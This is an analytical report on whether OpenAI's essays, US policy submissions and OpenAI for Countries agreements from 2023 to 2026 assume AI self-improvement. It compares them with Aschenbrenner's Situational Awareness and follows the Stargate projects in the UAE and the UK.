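# OpenAI's national-strategy proposals and Sam Altman's idea of an Intelligence Age

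## Altman's essays and what they say about AI improving itself

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Since 2024, he and the company have been telling governments what advanced AI will bring and how countries should respond, through personal essays, policy papers, formal submissions to the US government and agreements with other countries. Altman calls the period he believes is beginning "the Intelligence Age", a successor to the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages.

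Advice of this kind can rest on the belief that AI will soon do the work of building better AI, so that each advance speeds up the next and governments have little time to prepare. It can also rest on the belief that AI resembles electricity, and that a country gains from it by building the plants and wires and getting people to use them. A government that holds the first belief has reason to consider inspecting AI laboratories, and perhaps slowing them down, while one that holds only the second can think mostly about construction permits, power prices and training courses.

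Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, and building it is OpenAI's stated goal. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, describes AGI as "generally smarter than humans", while Altman (2025) calls AGI "a weakly defined term" and uses it to mean human level in many fields. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the most capable people at nearly all intellectual work. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI building better AI, with or without human help, so that each generation speeds up the next. An intelligence explosion is the very fast rise in ability that RSI might cause. The phrase comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. His argument, reproduced in Yampolskiy (2015), is that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses every human at such activities could design even better machines.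 Compute is the processing power, from chips in data centers, that developers use to train and run AI. Diffusion is the spread of AI use through an economy or across countries.

### A strategy that does rest on self-improvement

*Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, is a useful comparison because its national strategy does depend on an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner had been on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. By the time he published the series, Axios (2024) reported, he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

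Aschenbrenner thinks AGI by 2027 is plausible. He estimates that the chips in service by then could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers. Human researchers have been making AI algorithms about 3.2 times as efficient each year, which compounds to a factor of 100,000 over a decade. In the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he argues that automated researchers could make a decade of this progress in a year or less. His argument requires a millionfold increase in research effort to speed up progress only tenfold. He concedes that experiments need compute and that automated researchers would have no more of it than human ones, but he argues that they would waste much less because they would write fewer bugs and make better guesses about which experiments are worth running.

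Aschenbrenner's political predictions rest on how fast he expects AI to advance. In *IV. The Project* he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running an AGI project, with the leading laboratories merged into it and the core researchers working at a secure site. He writes that ordinary regulation "may be appropriate in worlds in which AI develops more slowly", but he doubts it could cope with an intelligence explosion.

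That suggests three tests for any other strategy:

1. Do its authors name AI-driven AI research as a cause of the progress they expect?
2. Do they ask for anything that makes sense only if RSI is near?
3. Would their requests change if RSI never came?

Aschenbrenner passes the first test easily and the other two fairly well. The fit is imperfect because he says that the threat of Chinese theft is in some sense enough by itself to require a government project, and he describes his main claim as a prediction more than a recommendation. He also expects many trillions of dollars to go into chips, data centers and power before 2030. A call for data centers, from OpenAI or anyone else, is therefore consistent with both beliefs and can't show which one the writer holds. This is why the second test includes the word "only". Critics such as Kannegieter (2024) think his case for imminent AGI rests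 on assumptions that need more scrutiny. They may be right, but to serve as a yardstick, his argument only needs to connect its premises clearly to its policies.

### "The Intelligence Age"

Altman published his own essay less than four months later, on 23 September 2024. It is short and makes a definite argument.

Altman (2024) begins *The Intelligence Age* by explaining that people today can do more than their grandparents could because they inherit better infrastructure and because "society itself is a form of advanced intelligence". He writes that AI adds to that inheritance, and that everyone will eventually have a team of virtual experts and children will have tutors in any subject. From the first paragraphs, he presents AI as a tool that many people will use and says the change "won't happen all at once".

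Altman thinks it possible that superintelligence will arrive in "a few thousand days", though he adds that it may take longer. If "a few" means two to four, it would arrive between 2030 and 2035. This forecast made headlines. Altman's explanation for it is that "deep learning worked", and he doesn't describe a runaway process. Deep learning, the method of training large artificial neural networks on data, got predictably better with scale, he writes, and people kept giving it more resources. He admits that many details remain open but is confident that "we will solve the remaining problems".

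If more compute makes AI better, the natural policy is to get more of it. Altman writes that the path to the Intelligence Age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will". He warns that without enough infrastructure, AI will be a scarce resource that countries fight wars over and that mostly serves the rich. He offers no evidence for the claim about wars. The claim about the rich is ordinary economics, since those who can pay get served when supply is short, and it would hold even if AI never improved beyond the models of 2024. Plentiful supply may still not be enough to spread the benefits, as Altman partly conceded a few months later.

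Altman mentions RSI in one clause, where he says that AI systems "further down the road" will be so good that they "help us make better next-generation systems" and advance science generally. People still make the systems, and the date is vague. He may also hint at RSI just before the forecast, when he sums up human history as learning to turn sand into chips and ending up with "systems capable of creating increasingly capable artificial intelligence". He could mean AI that builds AI, or simply computers on which people build it. Even if he means the first, he doesn't develop the idea. His argument runs from scale to compute to infrastructure to wide access, and it depends on the claim that deep learning improves with scale, not on either of these phrases.

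The rest of the essay is hard to reconcile with an intelligence explosion anyway. Altman expects most jobs to change "more slowly than most people think", and great scientific triumphs to come incrementally. He asks for cheap compute and an early start on managing the downsides, and his only example of a downside is the effect on labor markets. Of the three tests, the essay touches on the first only in passing and does not meet the other two.

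### What came before

Altman wrote about RSI in 2015, before he helped to found OpenAI, in two blog posts on the dangers of machine intelligence. *Machine intelligence, part 1* describes progress as doubly exponential, partly because of self-improving software. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked governments to regulate and suggested, among other things, that self-improving software should "require human intervention to move forward on each iteration". This request passes the second test more clearly than any other in his essays, because the rule would have nothing to apply to without self-improving software.

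In early 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still raised the possibility that an AGI able "to accelerate its own progress" could bring major changes surprisingly quickly. OpenAI thought a slower takeoff (the climb from human-level AI to something far beyond it) would be easier to make safe, so the leading developers might need to coordinate and slow down at critical moments. It also thought the most advanced projects might at some point have to limit how fast they increased the compute behind new models, and it wanted governments to have insight into large training runs. OpenAI gave another reason for slowing down that does not depend on RSI, which is that society might need time to adapt even if the technical safety problem did not require a pause.

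In May 2023, Altman and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever signed *Governance of superintelligence*, which makes the toughest proposals of all Altman's essays. It proposes an agreed limit on how much frontier capability may grow each year, and an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect and audit any project above a certain threshold. The three men justified these measures by the existential risk from very powerful systems, however those systems come about. The essay does not discuss AI speeding up its own development.

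Belief in recursive self-improvement (RSI) and support for strict controls do not rise and fall together in OpenAI's writing. Altman's September 2024 essay, "The Intelligence Age," barely mentions either, and the disappearance of the controls is the larger change. The essay does not call for inspectors, but Altman had asked for them for other reasons, so their absence does not show that he had stopped expecting AI to build AI.

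### Fast progress without self-improvement

Altman's post "Three Observations", of 9 February 2025, gives the arithmetic that explains how someone can expect superintelligence within about a decade without invoking recursive self-improvement (RSI).

The first observation is that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If *I* is intelligence and *R* is resources, then *I* = log₁₀ *R*, up to a choice of units. Raising spending from $10 million to $100 million adds one unit of intelligence, and adding another requires raising it to $1 billion. Taken alone, this observation implies steeply diminishing returns.

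The second is that the price of using AI of a given ability falls about tenfold every twelve months. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 in a year and $10 in two. Moore's law, which Altman states as a doubling every 18 months, would lower the cost only to about $400 in two years. In his example, the price per unit of text fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, more than the roughly 20- to 30-fold drop his rule predicts. But OpenAI sets those prices, and one pair of models is weak evidence for a general law.

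In the same post, Altman imagines a software agent that works like a junior coworker. It can handle tasks of up to a couple of days, but it needs lots of supervision and doesn't have the biggest new ideas. He then imagines a thousand of these agents, or a million. If the price falls tenfold a year, a thousand agents will cost as much in three years as one costs now, and a million will cost that much in six. The economy would change quickly because this steady rate compounds, even if none of the agents improved AI. Under RSI, the rate itself would rise, for example from tenfold a year to thirtyfold and then a hundredfold.

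Altman does not explain what drives the price down. Aschenbrenner describes a similar gain, in which a model released a year after the original GPT-4 was about ten times faster with similar reasoning scores. He credits a few hundred human researchers, so people were enough to produce the trend. It is less clear whether they are enough to sustain it for another ten years, and AI could be helping with the research even if the price curve looks smooth.

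Altman's third observation, the only one for which he gives no data, is that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". If value were merely exponential in intelligence, *I*, it would grow as some fixed power of resources, *R*, and more spending might or might not pay off. Super-exponential value eventually outgrows any fixed power, so at large scale each extra dollar returns more than the last. This is how Altman gets from diminishing returns to seeing "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop".

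His policy concerns in the post are about distribution, and he would have them even without RSI. He acknowledges that technology does not by itself increase equality and that the balance between capital and labor "could easily get messed up". He raises the idea of a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth, but suspects that driving the price down may achieve the same thing.

### The "larval" version

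Altman returned to the subject four months later in *The Gentle Singularity* (10 June 2025). He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that the most significant thing about advanced AI may be its use to speed up AI research. He argued that progress would look quite different if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month. He said existing tools help people find insights and build better systems, and called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", as distinct from an AI "completely autonomously updating its own code". Fortune (2025) also read the passage as a description of researchers using AI.

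Today's "larval" self-improvement is far from the full version. Altman's evidence is that scientists report being two or three times more productive, but doing a decade of research in a year requires a tenfold speedup, and doing it in a month requires a 120-fold one. Aschenbrenner has a good explanation of why the smaller gains don't simply grow into the larger ones. People remain the bottleneck until research is fully automated. If AI did 70 percent of a researcher's job instantly, the remaining 30 percent would still take as long as before, so the whole job would go only about 3.3 times faster.

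Altman also describes self-reinforcing loops other than RSI in this essay. He says that AI revenue pays for more infrastructure, and that robots may one day build more robots, chip factories and data centers. When he discusses the robots, he repeats word for word his remark about the rate of progress being "quite different". He seems to regard RSI and the other loops as one acceleration.

So the essay passes the first test. Altman recommends first solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to act reliably on what people want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company ...". He does not repeat his 2023 proposal for a slowdown or his 2015 proposal for a human check on each iteration. Someone who thought RSI impossible could agree with all of his recommendations. RSI is absent again from "Abundant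 Intelligence", which Altman posted on 23 September 2025, a year to the day after "The Intelligence Age". Its goal is a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, and Altman calls increasing compute "the literal key to increasing revenue".

### Essays as sales material

Commentators on "The Intelligence Age" looked at OpenAI's finances. The week after the essay appeared, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Karpf (2024), in *It's Time to Stop Taking Sam Altman at His Word*, noted that the company reportedly spent $7 billion a year and concluded that its main product was stories. The technology writer M. G. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, had wondered whether the essay's timing had to do with a research breakthrough, the recent launch of the o1 model, or the funding round.

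The essay's timing and content suggest that it may have been meant partly to help OpenAI raise money. Investors' money buys compute, and the essay presents compute as the way to achieve everything it promises. Altman's claims about scaling may still be true, but the possible motive makes it harder to infer what he expects from what he leaves out. A chief executive who is raising money, and who would rather not invite regulators to scrutinize his company's research, has reasons not to mention machines that redesign themselves, whether or not he expects them.

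The same caution applies to the more sober texts of 2023. Scott Alexander's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* asks readers to imagine ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change "starts to be a real threat". Such a promise requires nothing of the company when it is published, and the company may also be the one to decide when the threat has become real.

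Altman's essays show the case he wants the public to hear, but they are poor evidence of what OpenAI's researchers expect or how the company spends its budget. "The Intelligence Age" gives only half a sentence to the prospect of AI systems doing AI research. In June 2026, OpenAI listed an automated AI researcher among its three main goals and said that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028.

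## What OpenAI asked Washington for in 2025

OpenAI's policy papers are better evidence of what the company wants from government than Altman's essays are, because they contain requests that officials can grant or refuse. But for most of 2025, the company's policy staff were writing for an administration that wanted less regulation of AI and more American "dominance" in it, and the papers repeat both themes.

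### The Economic Blueprint

OpenAI released its Economic Blueprint on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump's second inauguration, and added proposals on worker training in February (OpenAI, 2025). The foreword to the updated text, *AI in America* (2025), compares AI to the car. Britain had some of the first cars, but its Red Flag Act of 1865 limited cars to 4 miles per hour and required someone to walk ahead of each one with a flag. American officials built better roads instead, and the US became the center of the car industry.

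The comparison is weak history. Parliament passed the act two decades before the petrol car, to control steam engines on the roads. The interstate highway act of 1956, which OpenAI later held up as a model, came almost fifty years after Ford's Model T. But the comparison shows that OpenAI wanted officials to see AI as an industry that would grow if the government built the infrastructure and kept the rules simple and national.

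OpenAI writes that "chips, data, energy and talent are the keys to winning on AI". It estimates that $175 billion in global funds is waiting to be invested in AI projects. It warns that whatever the US fails to attract will go to projects backed by China, but doesn't explain why the money couldn't go elsewhere.

OpenAI proposed "AI Economic Zones", where local, state and federal governments would work with industry to speed up permits for solar arrays, wind farms and nuclear reactors. Under a "Compact for AI", allied countries would ease each other's access to capital and supply chains and agree on common security standards. OpenAI also asked for "federal backstops", because private markets alone might not pay for everything. The government would promise to buy some of what new projects produce and take on part of the lenders' risk. OpenAI also wanted to require AI companies to give public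 universities "meaningful amounts of compute".

OpenAI calls the whole program "democratic AI" and defines it by three principles: a free market, freedom for developers and users to direct their tools in exchange for following "common-sense standards", and no government use of AI to amass power, control citizens or coerce other states. Altman had already contrasted a democratic future for AI with an authoritarian one in a Washington Post article of July 2024. The first two principles describe the conditions a company like OpenAI would most like to work under, and none of the three gives voters a say in what AI companies build.

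### Five requests for the AI Action Plan

Within days of taking office, Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments. OpenAI's response, dated 13 March 2025, came from its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2025), and made five requests.

Lehane first asked for preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter. Companies would volunteer to let the government test their models and to share what they knew about risks. In return they would get threat intelligence, an easier route to federal contracts and protection from state rules on the security of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. He complained of 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year. That count includes every bill related to AI, but the exemption would cover only those on frontier model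 security. His example was California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024. The trade favors the companies, because they would exchange state duties that a court can enforce for a federal partnership that Lehane himself calls "purely voluntary". He argued that a patchwork of state laws slows American companies, especially small ones, and that states would struggle to enforce the same laws against Chinese developers.

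On exports, Lehane started from the Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule", issued that January, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to American AI chips. He wanted to keep the tiers but change which countries were in them, with the aim of "winning diffusion", or getting as much of the world as possible to build on American AI. He borrowed two terms from sales planning to describe the market. The total addressable market is everyone who might buy a company's product, which Lehane took to be the whole world except China and its few allies. The serviceable addressable market is the part the company can hope to serve, which he took to be the countries that "prefer to build AI on democratic rails".

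Tier I would include allies and any other country that committed to democratic AI principles and posed little risk of letting chips leak to China. Lehane wanted no caps on the computing power these countries could buy. Tier II would shrink to countries with a record of letting chips leak, which could earn a move up to Tier I. China and a small group of aligned countries would remain shut out in Tier III. A country without free elections could qualify for Tier I, because entry would depend on its promise about how it uses AI and its record of preventing chip leaks.

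OpenAI used its most dramatic language in the copyright request. Fair use is the American doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's permission. Lehane argued that training a model qualifies because the model learns patterns and doesn't reproduce the works. He wrote that Chinese developers will use the data regardless, so if American companies lose fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". He asked the government to weigh in on lawsuits where necessary and to resist foreign copyright rules.

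OpenAI was defending itself against copyright suits from newspapers and authors, so it had a large financial interest in this point. That doesn't make the legal argument wrong, and American courts may well accept it. The claim about the race is harder to defend. Lehane considers only free use or no use, but American companies could also pay for licenses, which would raise their costs without ending the race. A few pages earlier, he accused the Chinese Communist Party of treating violations of American intellectual property "as a feature, not a flaw".

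For infrastructure, Lehane again proposed the zones and the Compact, and added a "National Transmission Highway Act" for power lines, fiber and gas pipelines. He also supported a sovereign wealth fund, government purchase commitments and guarantees, tax credits and loans. He asked the government to use more AI itself. He wrote that federal security approval for an AI product took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months under commercial standards. He also wanted agencies to pay for custom models trained on classified data.

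### The passage nearest to self-improvement

Neither the Blueprint nor the submission uses the words "superintelligence" or "self-improvement" or describes AI doing AI research. The Blueprint doesn't mention AGI either. The submission mentions it four times in Lehane's opening letter, but never in the detailed requests. In its public summary, OpenAI (2025) changed the freedom to benefit "from AGI" to the freedom to benefit "from AI as it advances".

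Lehane comes closest to RSI in that letter's three "scaling principles". The first two repeat Altman's claims about resources and prices from "Three Observations", published a month earlier. They also repeat his example of a 150-fold price fall over about 16 months, which is roughly 43-fold a year rather than the tenfold claimed. Lehane folded Altman's third observation, about the value of intelligence, into the first principle and wrote a new third one, that the calendar time needed to improve an AI model "keeps decreasing".

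This is what RSI would look like from outside, but Lehane's evidence is only a sign of fast progress, and he doesn't name a cause. He writes that computers used to take 20 years to beat humans at a given benchmark (a standard test), then five, and now take one or two. Rising budgets and better chips could produce that trend even if humans did all the research, and so could developers who tailor their models to the tests. How long a benchmark lasts also depends on how hard its designers made it.

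So the two papers fail the first of the three tests, and they also fail the second. Federal testing of models and protection against theft would both matter more if recursive self-improvement were near, but Lehane wants them because of spies and weapons, and those reasons apply to the models of 2025. As for the third test, all five requests would help a company that sells AI services, whether or not AI ever improved itself.

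Lehane wants the US to win the race with China for market share and for the values he thinks American products carry. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, worries about China largely because a lead of a few months could be decisive in an intelligence explosion. Lehane uses the race to support nearly everything he asks for, which is a reason to be wary of the argument. His main evidence is DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that had alarmed Washington in January, which he rates "at best on par with several US models". That supports his claim that the American lead is narrow, but it doesn't show whether copyright or state law affects the lead much compared with chips, where the US had the advantage and was using export controls to keep it.

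### Anthropic's answer to the same question

Anthropic (2025), a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, had replied to the White House a week earlier. It expected that "powerful AI" could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. On its website, Anthropic said more firmly that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

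Some of Anthropic's requests resemble OpenAI's. It wanted 50 additional gigawatts of power for AI by 2027, faster permits and AI throughout the federal government. It also wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, build up its own ability to test models for biological and cyber risks, and set security standards for AI data centers. It wrote that if evidence showed critical risks to national security, developers like itself "should be required" to test for them. On exports, it took the opposite position from Lehane. Under the diffusion rule, buyers in middle-tier countries could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review, and Anthropic suggested lowering that limit.

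Anthropic, which put a near date on extraordinary AI, didn't mention AI improving itself either, and this weakens any inference from OpenAI's silence. Both companies may have judged that the subject would not help them with this administration. Anthropic's forecast led it to accept that the government might one day have to compel companies like itself. Lehane, by contrast, wrote that America was approaching AGI, gave no date, and asked for arrangements that companies could decline.

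### What the government did

The administration went further on exports than Lehane had asked. The Bureau of Industry and Security ended the rule on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with it (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Like Lehane, the bureau objected that the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status, but it dropped the tiers he had wanted to keep and promised a replacement rule.

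The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) followed in July. An executive order of the same month, described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), set up a program to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and applications. Set against the March requests, the results were uneven:

| OpenAI's request | What the administration had done by the end of July 2025 |
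|---|---|
| Preempt state laws on frontier model security | Recommended limiting some federal AI funding to states with burdensome AI laws; no preemption |
| Keep the export tiers and widen the top one | Dropped the tiers; offered loans and guarantees for exports of American AI |
| Defend fair use in training | Gave copyright no heading in the plan |
| Finance and speed up infrastructure | Made infrastructure one of the plan's three pillars, with faster permits and a bigger grid |
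| Use more AI in government | Devoted sections to adoption in government and in the Defense Department |

Preemption needs an act of Congress, as Lehane had acknowledged in a footnote. According to Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan*, the Senate had just voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's tax bill. The funding recommendation was a weaker substitute. It would pay states not to regulate AI, whereas federal programs usually pay them to adopt federal standards. Just Security published the objection that this would leave a "regulatory vacuum" in the states.

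Lehane had written OpenAI's requests to fit what the administration already favored, so the parts of the plan that match them should not be credited to OpenAI. On finance he said so, endorsing "solutions already proposed by this Administration". In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic also found many of its own recommendations in the plan.

### From data centers to electricity

Later in 2025, OpenAI's papers focused on construction, and its requests grew. In June, *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* proposed an "American AI Leadership Reserve" modeled on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. Instead of storing oil, the government would sign long-term contracts for compute, which would reassure investors that there would be demand. OpenAI also suggested local "AI trusts" that would give communities near its Stargate data centers a share of the profits, somewhat as Alaskans share in oil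 revenue.

By September OpenAI had turned to electricity. Its *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) reports that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, a third as much as the entire US grid. On 27 October Lehane (2025) wrote to the White House again and proposed a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year, about double the 51 gigawatts the US added in 2024. He asked the White House to work with Congress on extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and grid equipment. He also repeated the request for preemption, this time for companies that partner with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's new name for the AI Safety Institute.

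In September OpenAI cited the doubling of ChatGPT's message volume every eight months as evidence that the investment in compute was needed. It did not argue that automated researchers would soon need the chips. Both the September and October papers end with a company description that calls AI "an innovation like electricity". On this evidence, OpenAI's case to Washington in 2025 was about infrastructure and use.

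The idea of a reserve returned in May 2026, when Lehane (2026) urged congressional leaders to secure "strategic compute" for national security agencies. By then he was arguing that models improve within months while data centers take much longer to build, so a government that waits for the next model before ordering chips will be late.

### The backstop dispute

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that a government "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance the company's chips. KTVZ quoted her calling it "the guarantee, that allows the financing to happen". With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower can't. The lender then charges less interest and lends more, and taxpayers carry the risk. According to Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers*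 (2025), OpenAI had committed to spend $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years and expected to end 2025 with revenue running at a little over $20 billion a year.

Friar withdrew the word "backstop" within hours. ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers* reports that she wrote the word had "muddied the point", which was that the private sector and government both had a part in building industrial capacity. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout the next day. Altman said OpenAI had discussed guarantees for chip factories but had not sought any for its data centers, and that if the company failed, it should be allowed to fail.

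OpenAI's own papers make this denial look narrow. In January, the Blueprint had asked for "federal backstops" for projects such as the power plants that data centers need. In March, Lehane had called data centers "capital-intensive" and then supported government guarantees and loans to pay for AI infrastructure. In September, OpenAI had called for loan guarantees that would let AI companies "confidently purchase US-made chips at scale" and reduce their financing costs, which is close to what Friar described. Altman's statement is accurate if "sought" means a formal application, but it leaves out much of what the company had been recommending for ten months.

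Senator Elizabeth Warren made much the same comparison in a letter to the White House, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). She suspected OpenAI of tying itself so closely to the government and the wider economy that Washington would have to rescue it. She overstated one point by reading the October letter as a request for loan guarantees that could prop up data centers. Lehane had proposed those guarantees for manufacturers of things like transformers and electrical steel, though he did want the tax credit for data centers, as she said.

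Altman had defended that request before Warren wrote. In a post on X, quoted in DZRH's *OpenAI's Altman urges US to expand Chips Act tax credit*, he called the tax credit "super different than loan guarantees". The difference that matters most for a bailout is that a credit costs the Treasury a share of the cost of what a company builds, while a guarantee may cost nothing for years and then a great deal at once if the borrower defaults. Either one would still move part of the cost of OpenAI's expansion from its investors to the public.

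## OpenAI for Countries: the offer, the agreements and what was built

OpenAI mostly asked the US government for things, but abroad it also had something to sell. From May 2025 it announced agreements with other governments, which are evidence of how the company behaves as well as how it argues. Several included dates and quantities that can be checked against what happened later.

The agreements grew out of Stargate, the data-center program that OpenAI announced in January 2025 with the software company Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. Stargate's first campus is in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI soon used the name for foreign projects too, including some in which it would rent chips owned by other companies.

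### The offer

OpenAI (2025) launched "OpenAI for Countries" on 7 May, saying that many governments wanted their own Stargates. It offered to help build data centers inside a partner country, so that sensitive data could stay there, and to give citizens a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture. It would also keep improving the security of its models, and both OpenAI and the partner would put money into a national start-up fund. In return, the partner would invest in expanding Stargate. OpenAI wanted 10 projects in the first phase and would coordinate all of them with the US government.

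Ten days later OpenAI added a short paper, *OpenAI for Countries: Our Approach to Security*, which is more explicit about American leadership. Its three principles are to extend America's technological lead, build an international coalition around "U.S.-built democratic AI", and keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. OpenAI counts the partners' investments in American data centers as one way it meets its security commitments, although they do more to fund Stargate than to improve anyone's security.

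The paper also requires OpenAI's direct approval for any access to its models or information systems. The company reviews the risks of each new model before deploying it and warns that some advanced models may be too risky for certain locations. A country could therefore pay for a data center and still not get the newest model.

### Stargate UAE

The United Arab Emirates became the first partner later that month. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI's partners were Oracle, SoftBank, the chip designer Nvidia, the network company Cisco and G42, an Emirati AI company. OpenAI also said the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide, but did not explain how this would differ from the access people there already had.

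The US government was nearly a party to the deal. Trump had visited the UAE the week before, and OpenAI thanked him for making the project possible. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the UAE got access to Nvidia's chips and other American technology, and in return agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American sites. OpenAI did not say how much the UAE would invest in those sites. It mentioned only the UAE's earlier, far broader pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

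Construction of the $30 billion cluster began in 2025. In February 2026 war broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel, and in March Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that included a map and named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

By September, Reuters' sources said, Emirati officials were redesigning the 5-gigawatt campus of which the cluster is the first phase. They would probably spread the later phases across the country and were considering air defenses and putting some facilities underground or inside mountains. The first phase was expected to go ahead with some extra protection, and its first 200 megawatts were still due that year. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI said it was making good progress.

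A few days later, the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ (2026), in *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ*, summarized a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had not signed a lease for the Abu Dhabi site and that the deal seemed to be on hold. OpenAI did not respond to the Journal. This account is second-hand and rests on unnamed sources. G42 can keep building while its expected tenant waits, so the account doesn't contradict Reuters, but construction is weak evidence of OpenAI's own commitment.

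OpenAI continued its other business in the country. On 2 November 2026 Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them as ranging from permits to the investments of Mubadala, a state fund, and *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (The National, 2026) adds schooling. These deals are mainly about using AI, which is easier to deliver in a war zone than a data center. Gulf funds were also reportedly discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). If they join, Gulf money will go to OpenAI itself as well as to American data centers.

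### Stargate UK

The British project got less far, although no war interfered with it. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), published that September, announced a partnership with Nvidia and Nscale, a British data-center company. OpenAI would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in the first quarter of 2026, and perhaps 31,000 over time. Offtake means buying what someone else's plant produces, in this case computing power, and agreeing to explore it did not commit anyone to a deal. At roughly 2 kilowatts each, including cooling, 31,000 chips would have drawn about 60 megawatts, a sixteenth of the power planned for the Abu Dhabi cluster.

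The quarter ended on 31 March, and on 9 April OpenAI paused the project. It said it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed, according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* reports that Cobalt Park, the only site the partners had named, had no planning applications for new data-center capacity and no construction under way. In July the Guardian found that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before the announcement, according to Stan's *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (2026).

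OpenAI's explanation is only partly convincing. By "regulation" it meant copyright in particular. The British government had planned to let AI companies train on copyrighted work, but retreated in March after protests from musicians and others. Yet OpenAI had presented Stargate UK as a place to run finished models for hospitals, banks and security agencies, which a rule about training would barely affect. Energy costs matter more to such a site, but British electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project.

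Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer of the British government, told Computer Weekly that both concerns were real but unlikely to be the only reasons for the pause. He said OpenAI's expected stock-market listing gave it a reason to cut risk, and suggested that the pause might also put pressure on ministers. Bloomberg likewise linked the pause to spending cuts before the listing, an explanation that fits the timing better than energy prices do. Another American company, Microsoft, pulled out of a separate Nscale project at Loughton, near London, in October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026).

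### From building to use

In December 2025 OpenAI hired George Osborne, a former British finance minister, to run OpenAI for Countries. In Newswav's *Former UK chancellor George Osborne joins OpenAI*, Lehane says the program had worked with more than 50 countries and that 30 governments had expressed interest in joining. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in January 2026 that eleven countries had signed up, each with a different kind of deal. Chile followed in November, bringing the total to at least twelve.

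That number exceeds the original goal of 10, but OpenAI had described those 10 projects as infrastructure partnerships, and many of the later agreements don't involve a data center. Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, named the first members of an education program: Estonia, the UAE, Greece, Jordan, Slovakia, Kazakhstan, Trinidad and Tobago, and the association of Italian university rectors. They get AI tools, training for teachers and students, and research into how AI affects learning. Osborne also announced work on health, disaster response and cybersecurity.

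The Chilean agreement contains even fewer commitments. OpenAI said it would support the use of AI in public administration, train civil servants and help start-ups, with backing from a US Commerce Department export program. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*, notes that the deal is non-binding, specifies no investment and leaves the details for later.

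Osborne justifies this shift by arguing that AI can already do much more than most people use it for, a gap he calls the "capability overhang". His main figure is that the typical "power user" uses seven times as much of the models' "thinking capabilities" as the typical user. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* explains that the figure compares users at the 95th percentile with those at the 50th, all on the same paid plan. Heavy users of almost anything use several times as much as typical ones, so the figure doesn't show that typical users are missing out. Osborne says the differences between countries already produce real productivity gains, but he gives data only on how much people use OpenAI's products.

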